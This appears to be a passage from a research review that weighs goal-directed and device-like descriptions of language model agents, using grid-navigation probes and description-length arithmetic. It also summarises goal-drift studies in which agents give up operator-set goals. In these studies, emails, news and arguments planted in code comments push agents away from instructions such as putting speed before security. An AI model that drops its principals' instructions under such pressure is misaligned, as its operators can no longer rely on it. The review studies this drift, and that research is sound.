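The most detailed study of one agent is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They generated 300 grids, with sides of 7 to 15 squares and layouts ranging from fully open to mazes without loops, and ran the model ten times on each.

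The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. Its behaviour is consistent with either a second goal, "collect keys", or a reflex of moving toward keys.

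Accuracy alone does not favour the agent hypothesis either. In the mazes without loops, each square has exactly one best move, and the model chose it 66.6% of the time. Encoding a move as "best, with errors" takes 1.00 nats, compared with 1.39 for blind guessing. But in a corridor with two open sides, the rule "move to a random open square" takes only 0.69 nats if the model never walks into a wall. A goal description that also rules out walls would take 0.64 nats. The choice between agent and device could therefore depend on details that accuracy does not measure.

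Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average, but it often missed walls. The researchers then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed grid as well as the real one.

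| Obstacle density | Best move on the real grid | Best move on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column suggests that some mistakes come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid. But the decoded map explains the smallest share of mistakes in the densest mazes, where mistakes are most common. Overall, the moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. This reversed when the analysis allowed up to ten candidate positions for the model and the goal. But a longer list of candidates makes more moves count as best, and a code length would have to include the bits needed to choose among the candidates.

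After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For plans of five moves or more, activations from before the reasoning were more informative, although the probe got only 7.3% of five-move plans completely right.

The study covers one model in a simple setting where the whole grid is visible. When parts of the grid were hidden, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, so the researchers left that case for later. Editing the activations changed the model's actions only when the researchers edited every layer at once. They therefore leave open whether the decoded information plays a causal role.

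### Goal drift over long contexts

Other researchers study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a simulated investment firm. In the system prompt, the instructions that come before everything else, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then sent it emails and news articles in favour of the other goal. The drift score is how far the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks falls below the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drift of 0.2.

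When the prompt stated the goal plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt nearly eliminated drift, but it returned when the model had to pursue profit first and go back to cutting emissions once the firm's assets passed a threshold. In that setup, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even though some had first phases of more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held.

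To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They infer that the models copy patterns in their own context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

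Some behaviour that looks loyal to a goal can also be described as a device copying its context. A model under pressure from emails can stay on course by repeating its early trades. The switch between goals is more informative. Suppose the model makes one of two choices each quarter and, as instructed, seeks profit for 32 quarters and then low emissions for ten. With an unknown error rate, encoding those choices takes 3.8 nats using the instructed goal and 24.9 using "do what you have done most often". But it takes only 7.5 using "repeat your last choice", because that rule is wrong just once, at the switch.

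Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps, though the older GPT-4o mini did drift. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

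The takeover would be a useful test for a switching prior, because a different model starts acting at a known step. An observer who sees only the trades should find a changepoint soon after the takeover if GPT-5.1 corrects the drift, but may find none if Qwen3-235B continues it, even though every weight has changed.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with an instruction such as putting speed before security. The code contained comments with arguments against the instruction. When the instruction was to put speed before security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate over ten runs rose from zero to 100% by the ninth task, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the instruction. Agents generally gave up instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions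 that favored them.

Twelve steps can be enough to favour a description in which the agent's behaviour switches. If an agent complies six times and then violates the instruction six times, encoding that record with a single unknown violation rate takes 9.4 nats, slightly more than blind guessing. Using two rates and a changepoint takes 6.4 nats. But a fixed rule that responds to the accumulated comments might do better, and scoring that rule requires a record of the comments as well as the violations.

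Different causes of drift can also produce similar behavior. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, where the intention is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, where the goal and its object are both present but the model loses the link between them. A single drift score does not distinguish the two. Saebo and colleagues met a similar problem when some violations became more common without any pressure. A second model that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm that these were deliberate, so they may have been failures of skill.

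### Context, memory and weights

The first view fits exactly when only the context grows, because the model is then one fixed function from text to next-token probabilities, and all change comes from its input. The observer has to record the whole context, including the system prompt, the tool results and the model's own reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that the reasoning strongly affects which action the model chooses. They took GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning from one grid position and attached it to the prompt for another. The model then assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the attached reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt.

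The observer must also decide whether the reasoning is an input or an output. Arghal and colleagues note that once the reasoning is complete, the model gives its chosen action a probability close to 1. If the reasoning counts as an input, a goal has almost nothing left to explain. If the observer leaves it out, the probability of an action is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, which repeated runs can estimate. The model itself is also available as the exact device, but listing GPT-OSS-20B's roughly 20 billion weights takes about 14 billion nats even at one bit per weight, far more than doing so could save on these records.

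An agent may also save notes or edit its tools, as the versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine do while their language model stays frozen. The second view is convenient here because behaviour can change abruptly and a log records when each edit happened. Over 1,000 steps, knowing when an edit happened saves up to 6.9 nats compared with having to specify the time. The observer needs a copy of the memory and tools after every edit, and a record of who made the edit. If the agent made it, the observer can also take the first view and treat the edit as one of the actions to predict. The drift experiments do not test this source of change directly. The comments in the coding experiment come closest, since files outlast a context, but the researchers wrote those comments.

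When an agent's weights are updated, the observer needs the third view, which scores a goal together with a learning rule. The observer would have to record the training examples or rewards and the training algorithm's settings, save a copy of the weights after each update, and test every copy on the same tasks. Without the training data, the observer could only treat each update as a changepoint. Xu and Rivera followed fine-tuning and found that their classifier separated the copies better as training went on, but they measured activations, not the choices of a learning agent.

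The fourth view applies to all three sources, because the observer has to decide whether to count an agent's notes, tools and training process as part of the agent.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to have used description length or Bayesian methods to compare agent and device descriptions of a system that learns or rewrites itself while its behavior is being recorded. The closest work on a language model covers only the agent description, and only for a model with fixed weights.

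Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a door. They gave each state a value v and made the probability of a move proportional to e^v for the state it leads to. They chose the values that encoded the model's moves in the fewest bits. On states left out of the fitting, the most probable move matched the model's actual move 45.2% of the time when the model chose after reasoning and 29.2% when the researchers made it choose before reasoning.

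There is no device to compare these figures with, and a very simple one might predict better. Before reasoning, the model strongly favors moving right. If it moves right in more than 29.2% of the held-out cases, "always move right" predicts better than the fitted values do. The fitted values also depend on 8,640 adjustable weights, while the grid has only 142 possible states, so a full code length would need a penalty for fitting those weights.

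The device half of the test is missing here but would be easy to add. The model's only input is the current grid and whether it holds the key, so the device can be a table with one set of move probabilities per state. The record has about 22 decisions per state on average, enough to start filling in such a table.

For learners, the closest methods come from psychology. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) use artificial agents as hypotheses about how people choose, and derive a likelihood for each. They show that in one simple bandit task, a Bayesian learner makes the same choices as a rule that corrects a running estimate after each outcome, at a rate that changes over time, so a record from that task could not distinguish the two. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits a model of belief updating and bias to each participant's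 choices and reproduces the main patterns in those choices. For a language model that learns from feedback, methods like these could provide the agent's code length, and an adaptive table of habits could provide the device's.
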